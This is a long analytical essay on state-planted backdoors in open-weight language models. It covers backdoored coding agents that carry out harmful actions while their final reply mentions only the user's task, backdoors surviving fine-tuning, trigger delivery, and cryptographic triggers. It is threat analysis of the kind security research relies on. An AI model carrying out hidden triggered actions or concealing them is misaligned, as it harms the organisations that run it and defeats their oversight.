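The experiments of 2026 concentrated on models with tools. Hu and colleagues poisoned the pre-training data of command-line agents, which then downloaded and ran an attacker's program. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to plant backdoors in two open-weight models that work as coding agents. An attacker who controls fine-tuning is closer to the position of a developer acting for its government. They ran the models in three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a computer and carry out its requests, often with all the user's permissions.

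When the trigger appeared in something the agent read while working, the agent requested a harmful action and the harness carried it out. The team tested actions that exposed data, tampered with the system or disabled it, and the highest success rate was 96.2%. The agent could still finish the user's task and mention only that task in its final reply. The team could also make a backdoor work across harnesses or only in one.

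Fine-tuning alone planted the backdoor but made the models worse at ordinary programming, so the team added a stage of reinforcement learning to repair the damage. Some of the finished models then beat the clean originals on standard tests, which would give users a reason to prefer them. The two stages took more work than the 30-minute BadSeek demonstration, so K, the cost of planting, is higher for a capable agent than that demonstration suggests, but it is still small for a company that already does both kinds of training.

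The 96.2% figure applies only when someone is running the model as an agent and the trigger has reached it. The researchers set up both conditions, but a state would have to hope they occurred.

### Who runs Chinese open models

Bot Mutiny reports the House committees' count that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for open models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) followed about 1,500 leading open language models and found that the Chinese ones had 1.15 billion total downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for the American ones. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million. By February, 69% of the new derivative models they tracked on Hugging Face were based on Qwen.

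Later figures are higher and agree less well. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads in the six months to August and over 300,000 derivatives, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Hugging Face published its own report that month. theCUBE Research puts Qwen's measured downloads at about two billion, and Constellation Research quotes a count of 151,448 derivatives. By 1 December, Hugging Face's count had passed 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site. These last two counts are consistent, because Hugging Face had been gaining 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. Alibaba's larger count may include models on other sites.

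The pattern holds in countries allied with the United States. In South Korea, 49.3% of the 1,845 models that local accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August were built on Chinese models, up from 22% in 2025. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), a story in China's state-run Global Times, attributes these figures to a South Korean think tank. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) notes that Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as its foundation.

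The House investigation named three American companies, which used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
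- DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and running costs.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot.

These uses differ in how well they fit the four gains. Anysphere's would interest a planter most, because a backdoor that made Cursor write flawed code would put flaws into its customers' software. Airbnb's customer-service assistant would be easy to reach, since any guest can write to it, but it can leak only the records that Airbnb lets it open.

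None of the three is a defence ministry or an arms manufacturer. Such organisations have the strongest reasons to avoid Chinese models, and some are barred from using them. Fedasiuk lists state-level bans in Virginia, Texas and New York, and bills before Congress would extend restrictions to federal agencies. The spread of Chinese models among start-ups is therefore weak evidence that they have spread among the targets an intelligence service wants most.

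Fedasiuk also points out that while most users of Chinese open weights run them on their own computers, many other people use Chinese apps or send requests to the developers' servers in China. These people already hand over their data, so a state would gain little by using a backdoor against them. A backdoor would be most useful against an organisation that runs the weights itself and normally sends no data to China.

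### Downloads and users

Billions of downloads don't mean billions of users, or even millions of organisations. Lambert and Brand explain that these statistics count any request to the server that holds a model's files as a download. Automated tests, bots and repeated fetches all add to the count, particularly for small models. One programmer whose tests fetch a fresh copy every time could produce thousands of downloads without putting the model to any use.

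Small models also account for most downloads. Hugging Face's summer report found that models with fewer than a billion weights had received 83% of downloads where the size was known, and models with more than 100 billion had received 1%, according to a Chinese technology news service, 腾讯科技, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Lambert and Brand, who count only language models that generate text, attribute about three-quarters of downloads to models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

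A bank is unlikely to give a model with under a billion weights access to its files, and the attack of Hu and colleagues worked far less often on their smallest model than on their largest. Larger models are better suited to serious agent work, but fewer copies of them exist. Qwen's models were downloaded about 55 times as often as Moonshot's, according to theCUBE Research, although Moonshot's are among the most capable. A state would therefore reach different people depending on whether it planted a backdoor in a small, widely copied model or a large one that does important work.

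腾讯科技 reports that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, and that 1.5% receive 99.2% of all downloads. If Qwen's 170,000 derivatives follow the same pattern, about 2,550 of them receive nearly all the downloads.

Download counts can also miss real use. A company may download a model once and serve millions of customers from that copy, so Airbnb's 80,000 exchanges a day could rest on a single download. Cloud providers keep their own copies, and other sites such as ModelScope have separate totals. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief, that no central data source is complete. A backdoor's value to a state depends on which organisations run the model, and download totals don't identify them.

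### Planting a backdoor blind

The developer cannot see who runs its model either. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer and had paid none of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so their names would not appear in Alibaba's accounts. The House Homeland Security Committee could demand documents, but it still found that a model can be downloaded, renamed and passed into other products, and that it is far harder to trace than a piece of equipment. The origin of Composer 2 became public only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model underneath.

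An intelligence service would be planting the backdoor before it knew who would run the model, though it could learn something from job adverts, technical papers, press coverage and the few users who announce their choices. Syros and colleagues assume an attacker in this position, who gives up all control at publication and can't choose the victim, the harness or the computer the model runs on.

After release, the planter also can't update the trigger, the behaviour or any internet address the backdoor depends on, while the systems around the model keep changing. A new harness may present files to the model in a different form, or the organisation may remove the tools the backdoor was meant to use. The developer can put an improved backdoor into its next model, but it can't make anyone switch to it.

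The trigger has to reach the model. An attacker can send it, for example in an email or on a web page that the agent will read. This requires some idea of who runs the agent and what it reads, and a system that processes only internal documents may never see the trigger. Alternatively, the trigger can be something already present in the target's setup, such as the organisation's name in the system prompt. This needs no delivery and could work on a closed network, but anyone who tests the model with the organisation's name will also set it off.

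### What survives further training

Even if a trigger reaches the model, it works only if the backdoor is still there, and many users modify the model before running it. Often the change is slight. Quantised copies store each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine, and converted copies change only the file format. Constellation Research's extract ranks Unsloth, an account that publishes quantised and ready-to-fine-tune versions of other people's models, as the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face. A backdoor would probably survive largely intact in copies like these.

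An organisation that thinks it has avoided Chinese models can still be running a modified copy of one. 腾讯科技 reports that most of the American open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models that had been fine-tuned, quantised, converted or adapted to particular chips.

Fine-tuning changes the weights more, but a backdoor can survive it. If a company fine-tunes a model on its support tickets, the tickets won't contain the trigger, so the backdoored behavior never comes up during training to be corrected. The changes to the weights might still disrupt the backdoor by accident.

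Backdoors have survived retraining in experiments. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a backdoor in a network that recognised American street signs and then retrained it for another task. The backdoor was weakened, but the trigger still lowered the retrained network's accuracy by 25% on average. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, designed backdoors to survive a user's fine-tuning on tasks such as spam detection, and succeeded even with limited knowledge of the user's data. A state that expects others to modify its model can presumably do the same.

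In current language models, the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* and those of Hu and colleagues mostly survived later training, while one that Souly and colleagues planted gradually weakened. The backdoors in *Kerkoporta* survived reinforcement learning, but the people who planted them ran that training themselves and could adjust the rewards to protect the backdoors. A company fine-tuning a model for its own purposes would not be trying to protect a backdoor.

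Some developers make derivatives by training a new model on an existing model's output instead of copying its weights. Ordinary answers contain no example of the triggered behaviour, so the new model usually shouldn't pick up a planted backdoor. However, the accidental triggers that Chen and colleagues found in code models did sometimes pass between models this way. Overall, a backdoor in an open-weight model will probably survive light modification. Whether it survives heavy retraining depends on how the planter prepared it and how long the retraining lasted.

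### From 10,000 organisations to five

To see how these conditions combine, suppose that 10,000 organisations run a backdoored model whose trigger has to come from outside.

| Condition | Share that meets it | Organisations left |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model | | 10,000 |
| Is of interest to the state | 2% | 200 |
| Gives the model tools, or accepts its code unreviewed | 25% | 50 |
| Ever meets the trigger | 20% | 10 |
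| Has a version in which the behaviour survived modification | 50% | 5 |

So the state gets 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5 organisations, or one for every 2,000 that run the model. Nobody has measured any of these shares. Doubling all four gives 80 organisations, and halving them gives 0.3, which most likely means none.

For any one organisation of interest that runs the model, the chance of success is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 2.5%. A state that wants to get into a particular ministry would be unwise to rely on that, especially as the ministry may not run the model. A state that would accept any five of the 200 organisations has better prospects. Even then, the last step may have the same result at nearly every organisation, because a popular fine-tuning method that erases the backdoor would erase it nearly everywhere. The state would then end up with either ten organisations or none.

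The numbers in the funnel also depend on what the state hopes to gain. Slanted advice needs no tools, so all 200 organisations would remain at that step and 20 at the end. For sabotage on a set date, nearly all of the 50 would meet the trigger, and about 25 would be harmed. But unless the trigger also depended on who the user was, the other 9,800 organisations would meet it too, and the state would have attacked thousands of bystanders, some of them in its own country.

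### Three campaigns that spread widely to reach a few

Attackers have accepted poor ratios like this before. In each case below, they broke into a software company and hid malicious code in a program or update that its customers trusted.

Piriform, the developer of the Windows clean-up program CCleaner, released a tainted version on 15 August 2017, shortly after the security company Avast had bought the firm. About 2.27 million users installed it. The code sent details of each computer to the attackers' server, which checked them against a list of technology and telecommunications companies and sent a second program to selected machines. Avast found 40 such machines, at 12 companies. Another security firm, Morphisec, alerted Avast to the tampering on 12 September.

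In the campaign that the security company Kaspersky named ShadowHammer, ASUS's own servers distributed an altered version of the tool that updates ASUS computers between June and November 2018. Kaspersky discovered it in January 2019, counted 57,000 installations among its own customers and estimated more than a million worldwide. The code stayed inactive unless the computer's network address, a number specific to its network hardware, matched one of about 600 listed in the program. Matching machines were meant to fetch a further program, but the attackers had shut down the server before Kaspersky found the campaign, and the number of machines they exploited isn't publicly known.

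SolarWinds makes Orion, software that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds sent out Orion updates containing hidden code, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The attackers went further into only a small number of those networks. The White House later put the number at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, revealed the operation in December.

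| Campaign | Copies distributed | Targets exploited | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCleaner (2017) | 2.27 million computers | 40 computers at 12 companies | 4 weeks |
| ShadowHammer (2018) | Over 1 million computers (estimate) | Unknown; about 600 on the list | About 7 months |
| SolarWinds (2020) | Up to 18,000 customers | 9 agencies and about 100 companies | About 9 months |

The ratio of targets to copies was roughly one in 57,000 for CCleaner and one in 165 for SolarWinds. For ShadowHammer it was about one in 1,700, counting only the targets on its list. The units are computers for two of the campaigns and organisations for the other, but the invented funnel's one in 2,000 is within the range. So the need for wide distribution to reach a handful of targets is not in itself a reason to think a state would reject the idea.

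The comparison makes the backdoor look more useful than it is in other respects. The malicious code in CCleaner and SolarWinds sent back information about where it was installed, so the attackers could choose which victims to pursue. Open weights have no such return channel. Tainted software also runs by itself, with whatever permissions the customer has granted it, while a model does nothing until somebody runs it and can use only the tools it has been given. Unlike users of CCleaner, customers may retrain a model before using it, which could weaken the backdoor.

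ShadowHammer is the closest parallel to a trigger, because its own code checked whether it had reached a target. The attackers had to know the hardware addresses of the machines they wanted, but they could revise their list. Kaspersky pieced together the 600 addresses from more than 200 different samples of the tool. Whoever plants a backdoor in an open-weight model has only one chance to write the list, before release.

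One advantage of planting a backdoor in a model instead of in software is that it might last longer than nine months. All three of these companies sent their customers a clean version, but nobody can recall a set of weights. A dormant backdoor also sends no traffic that a network monitor could notice.

A backdoor that steals data would create a return channel, because it has to send the data somewhere. The destination must be in the weights or in the text that carries the trigger. After FireEye disclosed the SolarWinds attack, Microsoft and others took over the internet domain to which the malicious code reported and used it to switch off copies that were still running. If the backdoor's destination were in the weights, a similar seizure would disable the theft in every copy at once, and the planter could not give those copies a new address.

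## Control after release: who else could use the trigger, and when to use it

After release, the planter can't change a backdoor in an open-weight model and may lose sole use of it. Every copy of the weights responds to the same trigger, so a rival who learns the trigger can use it against any organisation that runs the model, including those in the planter's own country. A state would therefore want a backdoor that only it can use.

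American intelligence agencies have an approach called NOBUS, for "nobody but us", which is to keep the weaknesses that nobody else can exploit and repair the rest. It is meant to address a problem that Buchanan describes in *Nobody But Us*. Governments now rely on the same operating systems, phones and encryption as their adversaries, so a weakness that lets a spy agency into a foreign ministry may also leave its own government's ministries open. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), gave the example of a flaw that takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit. The NSA could leave such a flaw in place because hardly anyone else has the computers.

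A simple trigger phrase has no such protection. It works like a password that the planter has to send to the target in readable form, inside an email or a web page. A target that keeps its emails then has the phrase and can try it on other copies of the model. Outsiders may not need to see the trigger in use. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that reads the weights of a fine-tuned model without running it and picks out one token of the trigger phrase from the whole vocabulary. Knowing that token makes the rest of the phrase much easier to find.

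### Dual EC: a weakness with a secret number

Cryptography can protect a trigger better than a password can. The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA designed and NIST published as a standard in 2006.

Encryption needs numbers that nobody can predict. A generator turns a small secret value, called its state, into a long stream of random-looking numbers. Anyone who learns the state can compute the rest of the stream.

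Dual EC works with points on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together. Adding a point Y to itself t times gives another point, written t × Y. A computer can do this quickly even when t is enormous, but there is no known practical way to go backwards and find t from Y and t × Y. The standard publishes two points, X and Y, for everyone to use. The generator then repeats three steps:

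1. It holds a secret state t.
2. It computes t × Y and gives out most of the first coordinate of that point as its random output.
3. It computes t × X, and the first coordinate of that point becomes the new state.

To most people X and Y look like two arbitrary points. But suppose that whoever chose them knows a number n such that X = n × Y. That person sees an output, works out the point t × Y from it, and multiplies by n:

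**n × (t × Y) = t × (n × Y) = t × X**

The first coordinate of t × X is the generator's next state, so the holder of n can predict everything the generator will produce. The output leaves out two bytes of the coordinate it is taken from, but the holder has to try only 2^16 = 65,536 possibilities to recover them. Someone without n would have to find it from X and Y, which is the backward step that nobody knows how to do.

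This comes close to the NOBUS ideal, because publishing the whole algorithm doesn't reveal n. Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out in 2007 that such a number could exist, though they couldn't show that anyone had it. In 2013 a New York Times report based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden strongly implied that the NSA had built in the weakness deliberately. NIST then withdrew its recommendation. According to Buchanan, the NSA had become the "sole editor" of the specification, and it reportedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to use the generator in some of its products.

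### How someone changed the lock at Juniper

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual EC to its NetScreen devices in October 2008. Organisations used these devices to encrypt traffic between offices over virtual private networks (VPNs). Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reconstructed what happened from dozens of versions of the devices' software in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018).

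Juniper replaced the standard's Y with its own point and said that a second generator processed Dual EC's output before anyone outside could see it. Because of a programming error, the second generator never ran. The same 2008 release also lengthened, from 20 bytes to 32, a random number that each device sends unencrypted when it sets up a connection. An eavesdropper needs about 26 bytes to recover the generator's state, so anyone who knew the secret number behind Juniper's Y could record VPN traffic and decrypt it. The researchers confirmed this on a real device by substituting a Y whose secret number they knew and decrypting connections from the recorded traffic alone.

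It isn't clear whether anyone knew the number for Juniper's original point, Y. Buchanan thinks the NSA was probably behind the 2008 change. Juniper denies acting at the agency's direction, and Checkoway and colleagues could not determine how the company chose the point.

In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Y with another point, changing little else except the expected result of a self-test. Presumably the intruder had made the new point from a secret number of their own. The intruder could then read the traffic, and anyone who held the old number no longer could. Juniper shipped the altered software for more than three years before it found the change in December 2015. The devices' output looked as random as before, so no test of it could have revealed the swap. The US federal government was among the users, and Buchanan considers it quite likely that the intruder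 was a foreign intelligence service.

The intruder replaced Juniper's Y without breaking the mathematics or finding the number for the original. This was easy because Juniper had already built the rest of the mechanism. A writer at Lawfare, a website on national security law, argues that cases like this show flaws in particular NOBUS schemes but don't refute the idea, and that the useful question is how long exclusive access can last. If somebody did hold the number for Juniper's first Y, their exclusive access lasted about four years.

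An intruder replacing the trigger is less of a threat with open weights, because copies already saved would keep the original one. The intruder could put altered weights on the developer's download page for later users to download, but anyone can also publish a derivative model with a new backdoor, whether or not the original has one. A rival who can use the planted backdoor gains access that is harder to get, to organisations that downloaded the genuine model from the official source and never saw a reason to replace it.

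### Athens: a wiretap waiting for someone to switch it on

Outsiders can also exploit a built-in weakness if its owner isn't paying attention. Phone companies must be able to tap calls when a court orders it, so the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson offers this function in its switches, the computers that connect calls. Prevelakis and Spinellis describe in *The Athens Affair* how intruders used the function to spy on the Greek government.

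In early 2003 Vodafone Greece installed an upgrade that contained Ericsson's tapping function. It had not bought the management software that normally controls the function and records every tap, so an auditor had no record to compare with the warrants. In August 2004, around the time of the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software, equivalent to about 6,500 lines of code, on three of the company's switches. The software used Ericsson's function to copy calls to phones the intruders controlled. The intruders listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and an employee of the US embassy.

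The intruders' software had its own trigger. When someone typed an ordinary command followed by six spaces, the switch stopped logging, silenced the alarm that should have reported this, and accepted tapping commands. A technician who didn't know about the spaces would have noticed nothing. The operation was discovered only because an update to the software in January 2005 stopped some text messages from arriving, and Ericsson investigated.

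Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say in 2007 who was responsible. The journalist James Bamford accused the United States in The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015). According to his summary for DeepSec (2015), a security conference, the NSA and CIA tapped Greece's phone networks with the government's consent to protect the Olympics and promised to remove the software afterwards, but instead used it to spy on Greek leaders. Neos Kosmos, a Greek-Australian newspaper, reports that his investigation drew on testimony from senior US intelligence officials.

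Spinellis notes in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that the cryptographer Matt Blaze concluded from the Athens affair that interception functions built into networks become tempting targets for abuse. In both the Athens and Juniper cases, though, the intruders first had to break into a company or have help inside it. A rival who learns the trigger of an open-weight model can skip that step and send text to whoever runs the model.

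### Triggers that only a key holder can use

A planter could avoid the password problem by tying the trigger to a secret key, as Dual EC did. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that this is possible for some kinds of classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, for example by marking loan applications as approved or refused.

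One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone with the matching public key can check. The planter adds a small checking network next to the classifier and gives it only the public key. The network treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the network overrides the classifier and gives whatever answer the planter wants. To get a loan approved, the planter changes a few unimportant digits of the application so that they form a valid signature for the rest.

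Goldwasser and colleagues prove three things about this construction. The proofs apply to any classifier and assume, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). First, someone who can only query the model can't efficiently tell it from a clean one. Second, even someone with the full weights can't efficiently find an input on which the two models differ without the key. Third, someone who has collected many triggered inputs still can't make a new one. They can reuse an old one, but only to get the output the planter already chose.

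The proof doesn't show that the checking network is hidden from someone who reads the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it in this construction. This is a serious gap for an open-weight model, because everyone has the weights, though it hardly matters for a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

Their other construction closes the gap for a narrow class of models. In a random-feature network, the first layer's weights are random numbers and training sets only the last layer. The planter draws those random numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a hidden direction. Adding a vector based on that direction to any input changes the model's answer. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. Even someone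 with the weights and the training data can't efficiently tell whether the model has a backdoor. But the trigger is the same vector every time, so anyone who sees an input before and after it is added can subtract one from the other and use the result on any input.

So in 2022 a planter could have a trigger that others couldn't copy or one that they couldn't find in the weights, but Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether one could have both. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues showed that one can, if the developer releases the model in obfuscated form. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. Their proof assumes a strong type of obfuscation that cryptographers have designed on paper, and they describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

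| Construction | Models covered | Hidden from people who only query the model | Hidden from people who read the weights | Others can't copy the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures (2022) | Any classifier | Yes | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Random features (2022) | Certain networks with one hidden layer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Obfuscation (2024) | Networks released in obfuscated form | Yes | Yes | Yes |

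None of these theorems covers a language model trained and released in the ordinary way. Kalavasis and colleagues extend their result to language models, but only with a further assumption about a function that hides messages in normal-looking text. A developer that published scrambled weights would also attract the attention it wanted to avoid, since people download open-weight models partly to study and modify them.

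Retraining may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that behaves identically and that doesn't change under further training by gradient descent, the standard method. If the whole model resisted training this way, users would become suspicious as soon as they tried to fine-tune it, but a planter could protect only the network that checks for the trigger and leave the rest trainable.

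### What poisoned data cannot do

The experiments described earlier planted backdoors by training on examples. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this method can't produce an exclusive trigger if the only information the model gets about the trigger's rule is which training examples show the hidden behaviour.

If the planter can train a model to recognise triggers from m labelled examples, a defender with m such examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is so complicated that nobody could learn it from examples, the planter's own training will also fail.

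Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. With 10,000 trigger examples, the planted models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders with the same number of examples reached 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule multiplied each number by its own secret factor, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. Both the planter and the defender did no better than guessing, because the models had memorised most of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers. The defender was also about as accurate as the planter on three kinds of trigger from earlier research, based on sentence structure, writing style and patterns of word choice.

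The defender does need examples, so a state that rarely uses its trigger has some protection if the trigger is complex. A single use reveals a fixed phrase. A subtle rule that took thousands of examples to teach would stay secret through a handful of uses, because the victims would have too few examples to reconstruct it. Kaneko's result shows only that no further barrier protects the planter once the examples are available.

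Kaneko's proof also constrains outsiders who poison training data more than it constrains a state. A developer acting for its government controls the weights and could write a cryptographic check directly into them, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024 for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The proof doesn't apply to that method. A state that wants exclusive control would therefore have to go beyond the cheap fine-tuning methods that made K look small, and anyone could examine the inserted check in the public weights.

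### Blowback

Blowback is the harm a weapon does to the side that made it. A backdoor in an open-weight model would cause blowback if a rival or criminal triggered it, or someone set it off by accident, inside the country that planted it.

The most often cited precedent is ETERNALBLUE, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. The NSA reportedly used it for five years without telling Microsoft. Buchanan quotes an NSA employee who said that "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable" if the tool got out. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained and published NSA tools, including ETERNALBLUE, which hackers used to infect hundreds of thousands of computers that did not have Microsoft's patch. Parts of Britain's National Health Service had to shut down.

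Microsoft could repair Windows, but nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already saved. A popular Chinese model also has many users in China. In early 2025, Chinese city governments, hospitals and state-owned companies installed DeepSeek's models in large numbers. If a foreign service learned a trigger in one of those models, it would gain a way into every installation of that model, subject to the same limits on tools and access that the planter faces abroad.

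The planter could try to protect its own side by secretly giving ministries and the army a clean version. But many officials would have to be told not to use the public one, and some would wonder why. Anyone who obtained both versions could also compare their weights to see where to look for the backdoor. The planter could instead make the backdoor respond only to foreign users, for example when the system prompt names an American organisation. That would prevent most accidents but do less against a rival, because the model can distinguish users only by the text it receives, and a rival who can get text into the model may be able to imitate a foreign user.

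A state that takes this into account has to add a term to the inequality from the first section:

**p × V > d × (M + b × R) + K + c × H**

Here c is the chance that someone else gains use of the trigger, and H is the harm they could then do to the planter's own users. This harm can occur even if the backdoor is never exposed, since a rival service that learns the trigger has every reason to keep it secret. The Juniper intruder had more than three years of access before the public learned of it. A signature-based trigger would bring c close to zero, but it would raise the chance of discovery, d, if people can spot the checking network in the weights.

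H also grows as more people in the planter's country use the model. If the model has more users in sensitive positions there than abroad, a trigger that both the planter and its rival could use would be worth more to the rival.

### Using the trigger now or keeping it

Each use of a trigger risks giving it away, so a state that has planted one must decide when it is worth using. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this choice for any secret means of getting into an adversary's computers. Their model has five quantities:

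| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | what using the asset today would gain, called today's stakes |
| S | stealth: the chance that the asset still works next year if the owner uses it now |
| P | persistence: the chance that it still works next year if the owner waits |
| W | the value of having a working asset next year |
| w | the discount: how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today |

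(P is a different quantity from p, the chance that a trigger delivers.) If the owner uses the asset now, it gets s today, plus a chance S of still having something worth W next year. That comes to s + w × S × W. If it waits, it gets nothing today and keeps the asset with probability P, which is worth w × P × W. Using it now is better when

s + w × S × W > w × P × W,

or, rearranged,

**s > w × W × (P − S)**

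The right side is what the owner expects to lose by using the asset. P − S is how much using the asset raises the chance of losing it. If using it doesn't raise that chance, P − S is zero, and the owner should use the asset whenever there is anything to gain.

W itself depends on how the owner will behave later. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die. Each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and the owner uses the asset whenever they reach a threshold. Let q be the chance of reaching it and G the average stakes when that happens. Then W = q × (G + w × S × W) + (1 − q) × w × P × W, which gives

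W = q × G / (1 − w × P + q × w × (P − S)).

With w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, the best threshold is 3, which gives W = 5.77. This agrees with the rule above, because 0.9 × 5.77 × 0.4 is about 2.1, and 3 is the lowest roll above that.

A higher P favors waiting and a higher S favors acting, although both make the asset more valuable. Waiting is also more worthwhile when a few events matter far more than the rest, as in international politics. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and everything else stays the same, the best policy is to wait until the stakes are at least 8.

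Axelrod and Iliev apply this to China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan in September 2010, after Japan detained a Chinese trawler captain. China controlled 97% of the world's rare-earth exports at the time, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others began investing in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again with the same force (low S). The threat would have lasted for years if China had not used it (high P), so according to their model China used it far too early.

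### How long a trigger keeps

For ordinary software flaws, P can be high. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that over three years, researchers independently rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of the flaws found in two popular web browsers. A trigger in a model's weights may stay secret at least as long. But it stops working when its target switches to an unrelated model, and organisations often replace their models within months. Some keep using a derivative of the same model, and a backdoor may survive light modification.

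Suppose the secret has a 90% chance of lasting a year if the state doesn't use the trigger and a 50% chance if it does. Suppose also that a target that likes new models has a 30% chance of still running an affected version after a year, and one that has built its systems on a derivative has a 70% chance. Multiplying these figures gives P and S, and the six-sided die gives the rest:

| | Target that likes new models | Target that keeps a derivative |
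|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| S | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |
| W | 4.05 | 5.18 |
| Use the trigger if stakes exceed | 0.44 | 1.31 |

In this example with invented numbers, rapid replacement encourages early use. The state should use the backdoor against the first target on any roll, because it will probably be gone next year. Against the second target, the state should wait only on the lowest roll.

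This calculation leaves out the costs of exposure. Axelrod and Iliev note that an estimate of today's gain ought to include such side effects. Let L = M + b × R, the loss that exposure would bring. In the example the chance of exposure this year is 0.5 with use and 0.1 without, so using the trigger adds 0.4 × L to the expected cost, and the rule becomes

**s > w × W × (P − S) + 0.4 × L**

If L is 20 on the scale of the die, the new term is 8 and no roll justifies using the backdoor. The state would then never want to use the backdoor in normal times, and it will probably expire before those times end.

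A war might change this. M and R are large in peacetime because there is a lot of trade and goodwill to lose. Once two countries are fighting, much of the trade has stopped and many of the sanctions are already in place, so exposure would do less damage to the state that planted the backdoor when the stakes are highest. If L fell to 5, the new term would be 2, and a roll of 3 would be enough for the target that likes new models.

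However, the state would have to plant a trigger in release after release to have a working one when a crisis came. If each release carried a 5% chance of exposure, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of ten was exposed. Users would then distrust the others too, much as importers stopped trusting Chinese rare earth supplies after a single cut-off.

The four possible gains also differ in stealth. Sabotage is easily noticed, so its S is near zero. Slanted advice might go unnoticed for years, so a state has little reason to delay using it. Theft and flawed code fall in between, depending on how carefully the target keeps records.

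### Access held for a war, and a weapon used once

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States attributes to the Chinese government, is the clearest example of a state apparently saving its access until the stakes are high. China denies involvement. In February 2024 American agencies warned that the group had got into the networks of energy, water, transport and communications organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. They concluded from the choice of targets that the group wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign, spied on phone companies instead.

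In the model's terms, S was close to zero, since cutting off a city's water would have revealed the access at once. P was fairly high, because the intruders mostly used genuine accounts and tools already on the network. But waiting was still risky. Microsoft described the group publicly in 2023, before it had disrupted anything, and defenders began to look for it.

A state that can keep intruders inside a target's network has less need of a trigger for sabotage. Intruders can check that their access still works, move to a new machine when the owner replaces an old one, and add targets as a war approaches, none of which is possible for a state that has only planted a backdoor. But a dormant backdoor needs nobody inside the network, so there are no logins for a defender to notice.

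The pagers that exploded in Lebanon and Syria on 17 September 2024 are a clearer example of a weapon that can be used only once. Israel had hidden explosives in thousands of pagers that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, bought for its members. A signal set them off within minutes of one another, and the group's walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands.

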